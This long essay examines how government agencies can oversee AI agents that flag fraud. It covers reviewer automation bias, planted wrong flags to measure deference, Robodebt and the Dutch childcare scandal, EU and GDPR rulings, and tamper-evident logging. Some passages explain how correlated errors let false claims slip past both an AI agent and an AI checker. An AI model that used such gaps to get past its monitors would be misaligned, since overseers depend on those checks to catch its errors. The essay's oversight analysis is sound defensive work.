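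A second reason for reviewers to judge a case before seeing the AI's answer is that people who see one largely stop admitting that they don't know. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people withheld judgment in about 35% of answers without advice and about 1% with it. Paying them for accuracy raised the rate with advice only to 7%, although it also made them more likely to override the advice. In fraud work, "the records don't settle it" is often the correct answer, so the review form should include that option, and choosing it should lead to a request for evidence rather than a frozen payment.

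Officials can't judge a case fully blind, because they know that something flagged it. The agency can still withhold the agent's reasoning and ask a neutral question, such as whether the city owes the cleaning firm for one job or two. If the provisional view adds five minutes per flag, officials will spend another 4,875 hours a year on review. On this evidence, I'm inclined to think that the extra time is justified only where a flag may stop a payment.

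### Evidence on both sides, and written reasons

A case file could also set out the evidence against the flag. Nobody appears to have tested this on fraud officials, but related results are encouraging. *AI Watchdog* cites research in which people judged better when a system presented its assessment as a question than when it gave a causal explanation or no feedback. For the cleaning firm, the file might include the question "Is there a work order for a second building?" and a link to the folder where one would be, to direct the official to the records. A paragraph arguing the firm's side would be weaker protection, because the agent that missed the work order would also write it.

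Requiring written reasons takes little effort, but agencies often require them only when officials override a flag, which makes agreeing the quicker option. An agency should require a reason for either decision. An official who upholds a flag should name a record they opened and describe what it showed, and the AI agent must not draft this reason. There is little direct evidence that this works, though older research found that people who expect to answer for a decision show less automation bias. The written reasons are also useful later if the supplier appeals.

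### A second reviewer

EDPS describes two ways for two people to review a decision. In a sequential review, the second person confirms or challenges the first person's decision. In a parallel review, each person decides without knowing the other's view, which avoids anchoring but doubles the work.

Suppose the first reviewer upholds 40% of wrong flags and 90% of correct ones. That leaves 27,900 flags, which a second reviewer could check in 13,950 hours. If the second reviewer is equally skilled and makes independent mistakes, the wrong flags acted on fall from 19,800 to 7,920, but the agency loses another 810 correct flags. The mistakes won't be independent if both reviewers read the same misleading case file, and knowing that a colleague upheld the flag gives the second reviewer another reason to agree. The second reviewer should therefore examine the records before seeing the case file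 or the first decision. Even then, a second review is hard to justify except for serious steps such as ending a benefit or referring someone for prosecution.

### Sending only uncertain cases to a person

An agency short of staff may let the agent handle the cases where it is confident and send the rest to human reviewers. This works only if the agent is rarely both confident and wrong. The EDPS warns that automated systems often can't assess the limits of their own abilities, so they may not hand over the unusual cases that most need a person.

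A second model may not catch those errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested AI systems that grade text against written criteria. Even at high effort, language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different type of AI judge. Passing cases from one judge to another brought only small gains.

A person should review every flag that could lead to harm, however confident the agent is. If an agent stops a payment without human review, the recipient may be unable to pay rent. An agent can more safely close flags on its own, because the worst result is a missed case, which a random sample of closed flags can detect.

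### Using another AI as the checker

A second AI can read every case file within minutes, so it is the cheapest reviewer available. Its value depends on whether it makes different mistakes from the first. Let *a* be the share of false claims that the agent accepts, *k* the share that the checker accepts, and *r* the correlation between their errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the share that both accept as:

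*ak* + *r*√(*a*(1 − *a*)*k*(1 − *k*))

Suppose the agent accepts 10% of false claims and the checker accepts 5%. Out of 1,000 false claims, the agent accepts 100. If the two make errors independently, the checker accepts 5 of those 100. In the worst case, it accepts 50 of them, because all the false claims it would accept out of the 1,000 are among those the agent accepted.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models with downloadable weights. They read the models' internal states and found an average correlation of 0.36 between models of the same family and 0.26 between models of different families. In the example, 29 false claims would get past both models at the first correlation and 22 at the second. Halving the agent's error rate while keeping a same-family checker would reduce the number to 20, so making the agent more accurate can help more than choosing a checker from another family.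 In the tests, changing families made little difference. Both models accepted 9.8% of false claims in same-family pairs and 8.9% in mixed pairs, and with another way of reading the models, the mixed pairs had the higher rate.

The paper also offers a test that works without known answers. The agency asks both models whether two invoices bill for the same work, and separately whether they bill for different work. If both models answer yes to both questions, they share an error. Passing the test is only weak evidence that the models don't share errors, because both can give consistent answers that are wrong in the same way.

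Adding more models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. With *n* judges and an average correlation *r* between their errors, a panel is equivalent to *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent votes. The measured correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, and when all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time. The study treated the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, so some of these errors may be differences of interpretation.

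A panel of AI judges can outperform its best member, though the one in Kohli's tests did not. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labeling products for online shops, 21 judge configurations were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, but together they still outperformed every individual judge. An AI checker can therefore be useful, as long as nobody treats its agreement as independent confirmation.

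Better models may still make the same mistakes as each other. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more correlated among more accurate models and among models from the same developer. Current models make fewer errors than the ones in these studies, but the remaining errors may be the ones they share.

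An ordinary program is a better checker for facts that a rule can settle. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) models an agent that matches purchase orders, invoices and delivery receipts and misses a duplicate invoice with altered payee details. The paper calculates from assumed values that an internal team using a second agent from the same model family would find and report 5.9% of such misses, while an outside firm using another vendor's model and a rule-based recheck would find and report 90%. Part of the gap comes from assuming that outsiders report more of what they find. The underlying point is sound only if the program reads the original records. If the agent received only the first 10,000 characters of a contract, a program that checks the same cut-off text will agree with it.

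### Why the override rate is not enough

An outside audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that scores the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. EDPS treats this as a reason to ask questions, but the rate alone doesn't show how well reviewers catch errors. Reviewers who override 5% of a system's flags may have caught every wrong flag if 95% of the flags are correct, but at most about 6% of the wrong ones if only 15% are correct.

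A high override rate proves just as little, because it combines four outcomes that *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* separates. The table shows these outcomes for the 58,500 flags, assuming reviewers reject 60% of wrong flags and 10% of correct ones.

| | Official follows the flag | Official overrides it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flag | 8,100 (correct adherence) | 900 (detrimental override) |
| Wrong flag | 19,800 (detrimental adherence) | 29,700 (corrective override) |

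These reviewers override 52% of flags. Someone tossing a coin would override 50%, but would act on 24,750 wrong flags and dismiss 4,500 correct ones. A manager who saw only the override rates could hardly tell the reviewers from the person tossing a coin.

### Planting wrong flags

An agency can measure deference directly by planting flags it knows are wrong. Airports similarly insert fictitious threats into X-ray images and immediately tell screeners whether they caught them. Those tests check whether screeners overlook a danger, but a fraud unit also needs to know whether officials accept false alarms.

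The test cases can come from old flags that investigators proved wrong, with identifying details changed. The evidence that a flag is wrong has to be where a careful official would find it, such as in a work order in the project folder. Some files should have a wrong amount and others should lack a document, since officials may catch one kind of error and miss the other. Staff should know that the agency plants cases, but not which ones, and a program should prevent planted cases from triggering real letters or payment stops.

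If a reviewer approves 40 of 50 planted wrong flags, the reviewer's *deferral rate* is 80%. The margin of error at 95% confidence is 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2/50), or about 11 points, so the true rate is probably between 69% and 91%. That is precise enough to show a serious problem, but not to rank two reviewers who score 80% and 72%. If five reviewers each checked 50 planted flags at half an hour per flag, the test would take 125 hours, less than half a percent of the year's review time.

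The agency should plant correct flags as well as wrong ones, because a reviewer who rejects everything would otherwise get a perfect score. It should also give some officials the same cases without a flag, to separate deference from ordinary mistakes. If reviewers learn to recognize planted cases, the measured rate at which they accept wrong flags will be too low.

Planted flags also let an agency test review designs on its own staff. It can give half the reviewers five minutes and the other half thirty, or have half record a provisional view first, and compare how often each group defers. Ugale argues that pilots and audits should examine how fraud examiners use a tool as well as whether its model is accurate. These tests are a practical way to do that, and they are more informative than results from studies of radiologists or students.

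How managers use the results matters as much as the test itself. Officials will start rejecting sound flags if managers reward overrides, and they will hide their doubts if managers punish individuals for failing. The EDPS checklist recommends looking for root causes rather than scapegoats after a failure. An 80% deferral rate across a whole team almost certainly has a cause that no single reviewer controls.

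### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act asks

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee any system that the Act classes as high-risk. The provider, meaning the company or body that develops the system, must supply it so that overseers can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The provider must also enable them to keep in mind that they may come to trust the output automatically or too much, a tendency that the article calls automation bias.

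Article 14's duty concerns awareness of automation bias. It doesn't limit how often officials may defer to the system or require anyone to measure this. An official with five minutes per flag could see a vendor's on-screen warning, be fully aware of automation bias, and still approve every flag. The article requires two competent people to separately confirm a match only for remote biometric identification, not for fraud flags.

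*Automation bias in the AI Act* criticizes the law on similar grounds. It argues that the law's focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of the bias, and that the awareness duty is hard to enforce. The deploying agency, not the provider, sets the workload and the targets.

### Green's objection to human-oversight rules

Ben Green, a scholar of government algorithms, raises a more basic objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He surveyed 41 policies that rely on human oversight and argues that most people can't provide the oversight these policies assume they can. People follow bad recommendations, and when they override a system, they often make its decisions worse.

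Green then argues that if a law allows a faulty system on condition that a person reviews its output, and the person can't catch the faults, the law makes the system look acceptable without making it safe. When a wrong flag does harm, the law also lets the agency and the vendor blame the front-line official who approved it, even though they chose the system, the workload and the screen. The VA's contract review had some of these features, since the VA's main defense was that people had checked the list.

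He proposes moving the burden to the institution in two stages. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then have to be able to review that justification, and a democratic process would have to approve it.

Reviewers can catch errors under the right conditions. In HMRC's pilot, experienced staff with access to wage records cleared 527 of 4,183 matches before HMRC stopped any payments. This weakens the claim that people can't oversee these systems. But HMRC later moved the same check to the end of the process, where it protected nobody from suspension, which supports Green's demand for evidence.

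Another reply is to design oversight on the assumption that reviewers will fail. EDPS describes one such proposal, which the legal scholar Johann Laux calls institutionalized distrust. Agencies would justify their systems, rotate overseers, spread decisions among several people, publish tests of how well the oversight works and remain answerable in court. The proposal is fairly close to Green's position, since most of these duties fall on the institution.

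The strongest reason to keep individual review is that institutional review doesn't examine the evidence in each case, such as the work order in the cleaning firm's folder. An institution can establish that 15% of flags are correct, but someone still has to find out which ones. Both kinds of review are needed, because institutional review decides whether the system should run and under what conditions, while individual review decides what happens to a particular supplier.

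Approval before adoption also has a practical weakness, because agents can change afterwards. Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) interviewed six German officials for *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* and found that oversight of digital projects usually consisted of separate approvals at particular events, with little supervision afterwards. Staff with heavy workloads tended to see oversight as a further burden. Six interviews can't show how common this is, but such oversight would work poorly for agents, because a new model version or tool can suddenly change what an agent flags.

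Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, proposes that American agencies keep a dossier on each AI system's purpose, testing, monitoring and versions. A sufficiently important change to a model would require a new legal process. Courts would give more deference to agencies that had audited their systems against set standards. Those audits would have to cover how officials handle wrong flags as well as the model's accuracy. Otherwise, judges would be deferring to the same false assurance that Green objects to in human review.

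## What is owed to a person or supplier before action is taken

An official who upholds a flag still has to decide what to do about it, from examining a ledger to referring the case to prosecutors. The more harm an action can do, the stronger the agency's evidence should be, and the better the chance the person or supplier should have to respond to that evidence.

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution required a hearing before a state ended someone's welfare payments, because an eligible person might have nothing to live on while waiting. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) it allowed the government to stop disability benefits before holding a full hearing. Under *Mathews*, courts weigh what the person stands to lose, how likely a mistake is, how far another safeguard would reduce that risk, and what the safeguard would cost. An agency that knows its hit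 rate can quantify the likelihood of a mistake.

### Seven actions, from least to most harmful

The table proposes a minimum for each action. Actual law varies by country and program.

| Action | Harm if the flag is wrong | Evidence needed first | Notice and hearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer look at existing records | Almost none | The flag | None |
| Request for documents | Some hours of work | The flag, once an official has checked the agency's own records | A letter that names the payment and gives a realistic deadline |
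| Delayed payment | Missed rent or wages | A specific record suggesting that this payment is wrong | Notice the same day, an end date and a quick route for hardship cases |
| Suspended benefit | Weeks without income | Verified evidence that this person is probably ineligible | Notice and time to reply before the suspension |
| Debt notice | Years of repayments | Proof of the debt and its amount, calculated as the statute requires | The full calculation, time to reply, and no collection during an appeal |
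| Exclusion from contracts | Closure of the firm | Proof of specific misconduct | Written allegations, the evidence, and a hearing if the facts are in dispute |
| Referral for prosecution | Loss of reputation or liberty | Evidence of intent, gathered by a trained investigator | Often no warning; the court holds the hearing |

Delayed payments are the hardest case for deciding whether notice must come first. The IRS rarely recovers a refund paid to an identity thief, so it makes sense to hold a suspected refund first and write to the taxpayer afterwards. But a delay with no end date is effectively a suspension, so the hold should lapse automatically unless an official extends it and records why.

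Referral for criminal investigation can do the most harm with the least warning. The агency gives little warning because a suspect who knows about the referral might destroy records, and because a criminal court will hear the case later. The agency must therefore apply a strict test before referring anyone. A flag on a duplicate payment cannot meet that test because it is not evidence of intent.

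An AI agent can draft a debt notice as quickly as a question to the person or supplier, which makes it easy to skip steps. An ordinary program should therefore block the notice until an official has recorded the evidence required to send it.

### How a flag reverses the burden of proof

The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. Someone applying for a benefit usually has to show that she qualifies. If the agency has already paid and wants the money back, it should have to prove the debt.

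The agency can still ask the person for evidence such as payslips, which is reasonable because she may be the only one who has them. But a missing payslip doesn't prove that she was overpaid. If neither side can establish what happened, the agency should drop the claim.

A flag can shift the burden of proof onto the person without any change in the law. The agency sends a letter asking the person to explain a discrepancy, and if she doesn't answer, it treats the discrepancy as proven. HMRC ended Child Benefit for families who didn't reply, and Michigan's unemployment agency also treated silence as grounds for action.

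Failing to answer a letter about a suspected overpayment is usually weak evidence that a person was overpaid. Suppose 15% of flagged people were overpaid, and 70% of them ignore the letter, compared with 60% of the others. Among 1,000 flagged people, 105 who were overpaid and 510 who weren't would not answer. A person who doesn't answer therefore has a 17% chance of having been overpaid, up from 15%.

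A good hit rate doesn't meet the burden of proof either. If 54% of a system's flags are right, each person flagged is more likely than not to have been overpaid. If that were enough proof, the agency could bill everyone on the list without opening a file, even though 46% of them would owe nothing. Legal philosophers have argued for decades about why such bare statistics seem inadequate as proof. In practice, the hit rate can justify investigating the people on the list, but the agency needs evidence about each person to establish a debt.

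### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme was a data match that led automatically to debts, and it involved no AI agent. It began with pilots in 2015, went fully online in September 2016 and ended in November 2019. (Amounts here are in Australian dollars.)

For years, the Department of Human Services had compared the income that benefit recipients reported with what their employers told the tax office. When the two disagreed, a compliance officer checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, required more detail from the employer. Officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. Robodebt was meant to cover 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, with as little staff involvement as possible. These figures come from the royal commission's overview, which the law blog barnoldlaw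 reprinted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023).

**Income averaging.** Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax data often gave only a total for the year. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) explains that the system divided this total evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

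Suppose a student earns $13,000 in a year from ten fortnights of full-time work. In the other 16 fortnights she has no job, correctly reports no income and receives $500 in benefits each fortnight. Under a simplified benefit rule, she can earn $100 a fortnight without losing any benefit, then loses 50 cents of benefit for every further dollar.

| Per fortnight | 10 fortnights at work | 16 fortnights on benefit |
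|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | $1,300 | $0 |
| Averaged earnings ($13,000 / 26) | $500 | $500 |
| Benefit paid | $0 | $500 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | Not claimed | $300 |
| Apparent overpayment | $0 | $200 |

Although she owes nothing, her apparent debt is 16 × $200, or $3,200. The scheme could add a 10% penalty, bringing the total to $3,520.

Averaging can also miss real overpayments. If someone earned $1,300 in one fortnight and hid it, the average would be $50 a fortnight, which is below the $100 allowance, so no debt would appear. The method works only for people with steady earnings all year. A report for the royal commission, summarized in The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, found that steady earnings were unlikely for many recipients, particularly students, whose academic year doesn't coincide with the tax year.

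The department asked people to explain discrepancies up to about five years old, although its website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. It wrote to the addresses it had on file, which could be years out of date. Staff left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters to push people online. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact, so the department had good reason to expect that most debts would be based on averaging. By January 27, 2017, it had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those in the online scheme.

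Answering didn't always help. Some people logged on and correctly confirmed the annual total, but nobody warned them that the system would then average it. The debt notices didn't explain the calculation, so recipients couldn't find the mistake.

The debts were unlawful because the Social Security Act based entitlement on actual fortnightly income, and an average doesn't establish what a person earned in a particular fortnight. The penalty had a further defect, because it could be imposed only with evidence that the person had failed to report a change in income.

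In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefit policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the Act. A briefing in February 2015 told ministers that the plan would need new legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet the next month did not mention averaging and falsely said that the way income was assessed would not change.

The scheme lasted until 2019. That September, the Solicitor-General advised that aspects of averaging didn't comply with the law. The government then accepted, in a test case brought by a recipient, Deanna Amato, that averaged tax data alone could not establish a debt. According to BTW Media, the case ended in orders the government consented to, not in a judgment after a contested trial.

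In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the federal judge who approved the latest settlement (Beach, 2026) put the unlawful debts at $1.763 billion or more, against about 433,000 people. The government collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them, an average of nearly $2,000 each.

In its July 2023 report, the royal commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. It found that Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, allowed Cabinet to be misled because he didn't ask why the advice about legislation had apparently reversed.

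The commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which published its findings in March 2026. The anti-corruption commission found serious corrupt conduct by two officials. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled another department while the Cabinet submission was being prepared, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four, including Morrison. It did not refer either official to prosecutors because there was too little evidence admissible in a criminal court.

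A class action settled in 2021 for about $112 million, on top of refunds. The royal commission then made public thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had not seen, and two claimants sought to reopen the case. On June 23, 2026, Beach approved a second settlement of up to $548.5 million, of which $475 million is compensation and the rest is for legal and administrative costs.

People who repaid money they didn't owe can take a fixed $1,750. Others with averaged debts can take $1,000 if they show that the debt caused them a loss. Claimants can instead choose an individual assessment, which allows up to $50,000 for psychiatric illness. In *New robodebt class action settlement*, updated in October 2026, Services Australia expects the fixed payments by March 2027 and the first individually assessed payments in mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended.

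Even this remedy depended on people answering a letter, because only those who registered by May 15, 2026, can receive anything. About 125,000 did, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). One objector told the court that the first settlement had required no registration, and that vulnerable people were unlikely to realize that this one did. The New Daily puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion, although the budget package that included the scheme was supposed to save $1.7 billion over five years.

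### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, a harsh rule for recovering childcare benefits left parents with ruinous debts over small mistakes. The tax authority used a scoring model to help decide which claims to check. *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports that the model used nationality as a predictor, and that officials' decisions then discriminated against minorities. Apart from the model, the authority also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because it suspected the childcare agency they used.

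Parents had to pay part of the childcare costs themselves. If they couldn't show that they had paid their full share, the authority reclaimed the benefit for the entire year. A parent who had received €10,000 and was €200 short on her own share could owe the full €10,000. Many families owed tens of thousands of euros, and the authority denied standard repayment plans to those it labeled grossly negligent.

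For years, appeals didn't correct this because the Council of State, the highest court for these cases, accepted the all-or-nothing reading of the law. A parent could give an honest explanation for the €200 and still lose. The court changed its position in October 2019 and allowed proportionate recovery. A parliamentary inquiry condemned the affair in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. The government offered each recognized victim at least €30,000, with more for those who could prove larger losses. Tens of thousands of parents have qualified, but the larger claims have taken years to assess.

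A fairer model would have spread suspicion more evenly but left the recovery rule in place. Proportionate recovery would have helped everyone, including parents selected at random. Before using an AI agent, an agency should therefore check what its existing rules do to a person who has made a small mistake, because the agent will apply those rules to many more people.

### When a flag counts as the decision

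Under Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people have a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right can apply even when an agency says, as agencies often do, that its system only advises and a person decides.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice considered whether a credit score could be such a decision. The full ruling appears with Noguera's *Introductory Note to Case C-634/21*. A lender had refused a German woman a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and the general method but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also said its customers made the actual decisions.

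The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there would be a gap in protection, because the bank that made the decision couldn't explain the score, and SCHUFA, which could, would not have made a decision. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the result depended on the German court's factual finding that a low score led the bank to refuse the loan in almost all cases.

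Such decisions are unlawful unless the person explicitly consents, a contract requires them, or a law authorizes them and provides safeguards. Government agencies will usually have to rely on such a law. The GDPR's preamble lists monitoring fraud and tax evasion as a purpose for which a law may authorize these decisions. According to the Court, the safeguards must include at least the right to human intervention, to express a view and to challenge the decision. The law must also require steps to minimize errors.

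The SCHUFA ruling concerned a probability, so it is uncertain whether it applies to a written case file. If a vendor's agent prepares the file and the agency nearly always follows it, the situation closely resembles the one in SCHUFA. If the agency runs the agent itself, the gap in protection is smaller because the same body has the explanation and makes the decision. But an official who approves every file without opening the records has hardly made a decision, whoever runs the agent.

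The Court didn't say what percentage counts as "almost all", and a high approval rate is ambiguous anyway. The rate at which officials accept wrong flags planted as a test is better evidence. An agency can plausibly argue that people make its decisions if its officials reject most of the planted flags, but will find this harder to argue if it has never run such a test.

### What the agency has to explain

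The Court of Justice of the European Union addressed explanations of automated assessments in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment found her credit too poor. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet, which had made the assessment, sent her information suggesting that her credit was very good.

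The Court held that a person subject to an automated decision can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and understandable, and must tell her which of her data the system used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies this. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

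Two sentences would have been enough for the student in the Robodebt example to find the error immediately: "We divided your annual earnings of $13,000 by 26. If you earned nothing in the fortnights when you claimed, you owe us nothing."

An agent's log of tool calls is necessary evidence for an auditor, but under this ruling it would be a poor explanation for the person concerned. The agent's own summary is easier to read, but it may not describe what the agent "actually applied". The agency should write the explanation from the records that the official relied on. It can also test a stated reason. If the case file gives a mismatched address as the reason for the flag, the agency can correct the address in a copy of the records and run the agent ten times. If the agent still flags the case nine times, the address was probably not the main reason.

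The ruling covers only automated decisions, so it may not apply when a human really reviews the case. The agency still has little reason to explain its decision less fully, because administrative law in many countries separately requires officials to give reasons, and an official who really made the decision should be able to state them.

### The case for secrecy

Agencies have a legitimate reason to hide some of their methods. If a city announces that it checks every invoice above $10,000, a dishonest supplier will send two for $9,900. Someone filing many false claims could also compare the rejection letters to work out which features attract attention. Agencies would then catch less fraud, and honest taxpayers would bear the cost.

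This argument is strongest for the rules that select cases and weakest for the evidence in a particular case. Telling the cleaning firm which two invoices look like duplicates wouldn't help it cheat next time, so the city can disclose the invoices and still keep its thresholds secret. Some methods also work when everyone knows about them. For example, a supplier who knows that the city checks 2% of payments at random can't avoid the sample.

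An agency can disclose a fraud filter's errors without revealing how the filter works. The US Treasury's inspector general redacted the feature that one IRS filter used but published the number of legitimate returns it had stopped. Outsiders could see that the filter had become less accurate, and fraudsters learned nothing about how to avoid it.

The Dutch government's SyRI system linked official records and applied a risk model to find possible welfare fraud. The government defended it by arguing that people could change their behavior to avoid detection if they knew how the model worked. In February 2020, a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, partly because nobody outside the government could check how the system worked. The court didn't hold that every detail of a fraud model must be public.

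Under *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a company that claims a trade secret has to give the information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. National law can't exclude all such information from disclosure in advance. The ruling dealt with trade secrets and other people's data rather than fraud detection, and the GDPR lets legislatures restrict access for purposes such as taxation and social security, provided the restriction is necessary and proportionate. Confidential review by a judge is a sensible model for detection methods too, although the person has to trust someone else to find any error.

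How much information the agency may withhold should depend on the action it is taking. It can keep its reasons for examining a case more closely confidential, but it shouldn't collect a debt on evidence the person has never seen. If disclosing the evidence would do too much damage, the agency should give up the debt.

### A notice that someone can answer

A usable first letter to the cleaning firm might read:

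> We paid you $8,400 on March 4 for invoice 2026-118 and $8,400 on March 20 for invoice 2026/118. We think both were for the same job, because we found only one work order. We have not decided that you owe us money. If you did two jobs, or have already repaid us, please send us something that shows it by April 30. An email or a photograph is fine. We will keep paying your other invoices in the meantime. A computer system picked out this payment and Ruth Hale in our accounts office checked it. You can call her on the number below. If she decides that you owe us money, you can appeal, and we won't collect anything until the appeal is over.

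The letter identifies the evidence, what would change the city's conclusion and who is responsible. Caputo similarly distinguishes between understanding the reasons for a decision and being able to identify the official or institution behind it. A firm that receives a well-reasoned but anonymous letter has nobody to contact.

The letter also has to reach the person. In Robodebt, many people first heard of their debt from a debt collector. Before an agency acts because someone has not replied, it should check that the address is current and try a second channel, such as a telephone call. Some people will need help to reply. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended considering a national telephone line for the advocacy groups that assist them.

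An appeal needs a decision-maker who took no part in the original decision and can see the source records, not just the agent's case file. The appeal should also be able to correct the method. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that Robodebt recipients repeatedly won at the tribunal. The department still kept using income averaging on everyone else. When an appeal body rejects a method, the agency should either challenge the ruling in a higher court or stop using the method and reopen similar cases. Those cases should be easy to find when an agent was used, because its log shows which ones relied on the same check.

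The share of appeals that succeed does not measure the system's error rate, because people who owe nothing may pay a small alleged debt when contesting it takes too long, and the people most harmed may be the least able to appeal.

### How suppliers differ from individuals

A supplier often has a stronger claim to payment than a benefit recipient, but a weaker right to an explanation. If the cleaning firm has done the work, the city owes it the contract price, and the firm can sue if the city doesn't pay. Many countries also make public bodies pay interest on late payments. The city therefore needs a good reason to withhold payment for finished work, and it should withhold only the disputed amount.

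The GDPR, however, protects natural persons, so a limited company can't use the *SCHUFA* or *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* rulings to demand an explanation of its own risk score, although a self-employed cleaner might. Companies have to rely on the contract, procurement law and general administrative law. An agency can remove this difference by sending companies and individuals the same kind of notice, at almost no extra cost.

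Before excluding a contractor from future contracts, US federal agencies have long had to notify it, give it 30 days to respond and, where there is no conviction, prove that the grounds are more likely than not true (a "preponderance of the evidence"). EU procurement law generally limits exclusion to three years where there is no conviction. It also lets a firm show that it has become reliable again, for example by paying for the damage and changing its staff or controls.

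A risk-detection agent could in effect exclude a firm without any of these protections. Suppose the agent labels the cleaning firm "high risk" after one wrong flag, and every purchasing officer in the city can see the label. Nobody formally excludes the firm, but it stops winning work and never learns why. Purchasing officers should see only findings that the firm has had a chance to answer, and the city should remove the label when it clears the flag.

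Suppliers also vary greatly in size. A national contractor has lawyers and can wait three months for $8,400, while a cleaner with two employees may be unable to pay them on Friday without it. When an agency delays or suspends a payment, it should consider how much the recipient depends on the money and give a small firm the same quick hardship route as a family.

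## Records, monitoring and outside audit

Suppose the cleaning firm complains in November about the letter the city sent it in April. By then the ledger has changed, the vendor may have replaced the model, and the official who checked the flag may have left. The city can explain what happened only if it recorded the details at the time.

### A sample record

A complete record of that flag might look like this:

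| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Payment | $8,400 to the cleaning firm on March 20, invoice 2026/118 |
| System | Duplicate-payment agent, release 3.2, with the exact model version and settings |
| Instructions | Prompt version 14, stored in full; flagging threshold 20% |
| Data as it stood | Ledger copy from April 6, 11 p.m.; agent read all 2,512 first-quarter payments; no access to email |
| Tool calls, April 7 | Ledger: two payments of the same amount. Invoices: opened both, all pages. Work orders: searched the Main Street folder, found one. Refunds: none |
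| Case file | The version the official saw, with every source link |
| Reviewing official | Ruth Hale; view before opening the case file: "can't tell"; opened both invoices and the work order; 22 minutes |
| Decision and reason | April 8: ask the firm, keep paying its other invoices. "I found one work order for two invoices." |
| Reply | April 15: firm sent a signed work order for a second building |
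| Outcome | Wrong flag, closed April 16, no money withheld |
| Repair | April 21: release 3.3 searches work orders by supplier; staff reopened six similar flags |

The agent made its mistake when searching for work orders. It looked in only one building's folder and reported the one work order it found there. The case file was incomplete but contained nothing false, so the mistake is visible only in the log of tool calls.

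The city can't rely on running the agent again to check an old flag. If the firm had repaid the money on April 10, a rerun in November would find the refund and clear the firm, and the April flag would look careless even though it was reasonable at the time. A language model's output is also partly random, and vendors withdraw old models. So the city has to store what the agent received and what it produced. Few agencies seem to require this yet. Schmitz and colleagues interviewed German organizations and found that few had logging rules specific to AI.

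A log is weaker evidence if the people under examination can edit it. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade evidence by who could have altered it without detection. The agent's own account ranks lowest, followed by ordinary logs, which the operator or vendor could rewrite. Signed logs rank higher when an outsider holds their digital fingerprint. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the log, and it changes if anyone alters a single character. The top grade requires secure hardware that can prove which program produced the log. A small city can get much of the benefit by sending the fingerprint of each day's log to its outside auditor.

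A fingerprint doesn't show that a record is complete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a verification company that checked 3,413 web addresses and had to exclude 82 because it might have read only part of the page. In 74 of those cases, its software had stopped at exactly its size limit. The fingerprints were correct only for the part of each page that the software had read. The VA's contract script had the same weakness because it read only the first 10,000 characters of each document. The sample record therefore includes how many payments the agent read and what it couldn't access.

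### What to measure, and when to stop

A system can pass its tests before launch and get worse afterwards. Caputo gives the example of a model trained on pre-pandemic disability claims, which may handle long COVID claims badly. An agency should decide before launch which results would make it stop the system, because a manager who has promised savings will find reasons to continue. The limits below are worked examples, not legal standards, and each agency would have to calculate its own.

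| Measure | How to count it | Example limit | What stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | Irregular cases among 200 random flags, followed until all are closed | Fewer than 94, if the pilot found 54% | New flags |
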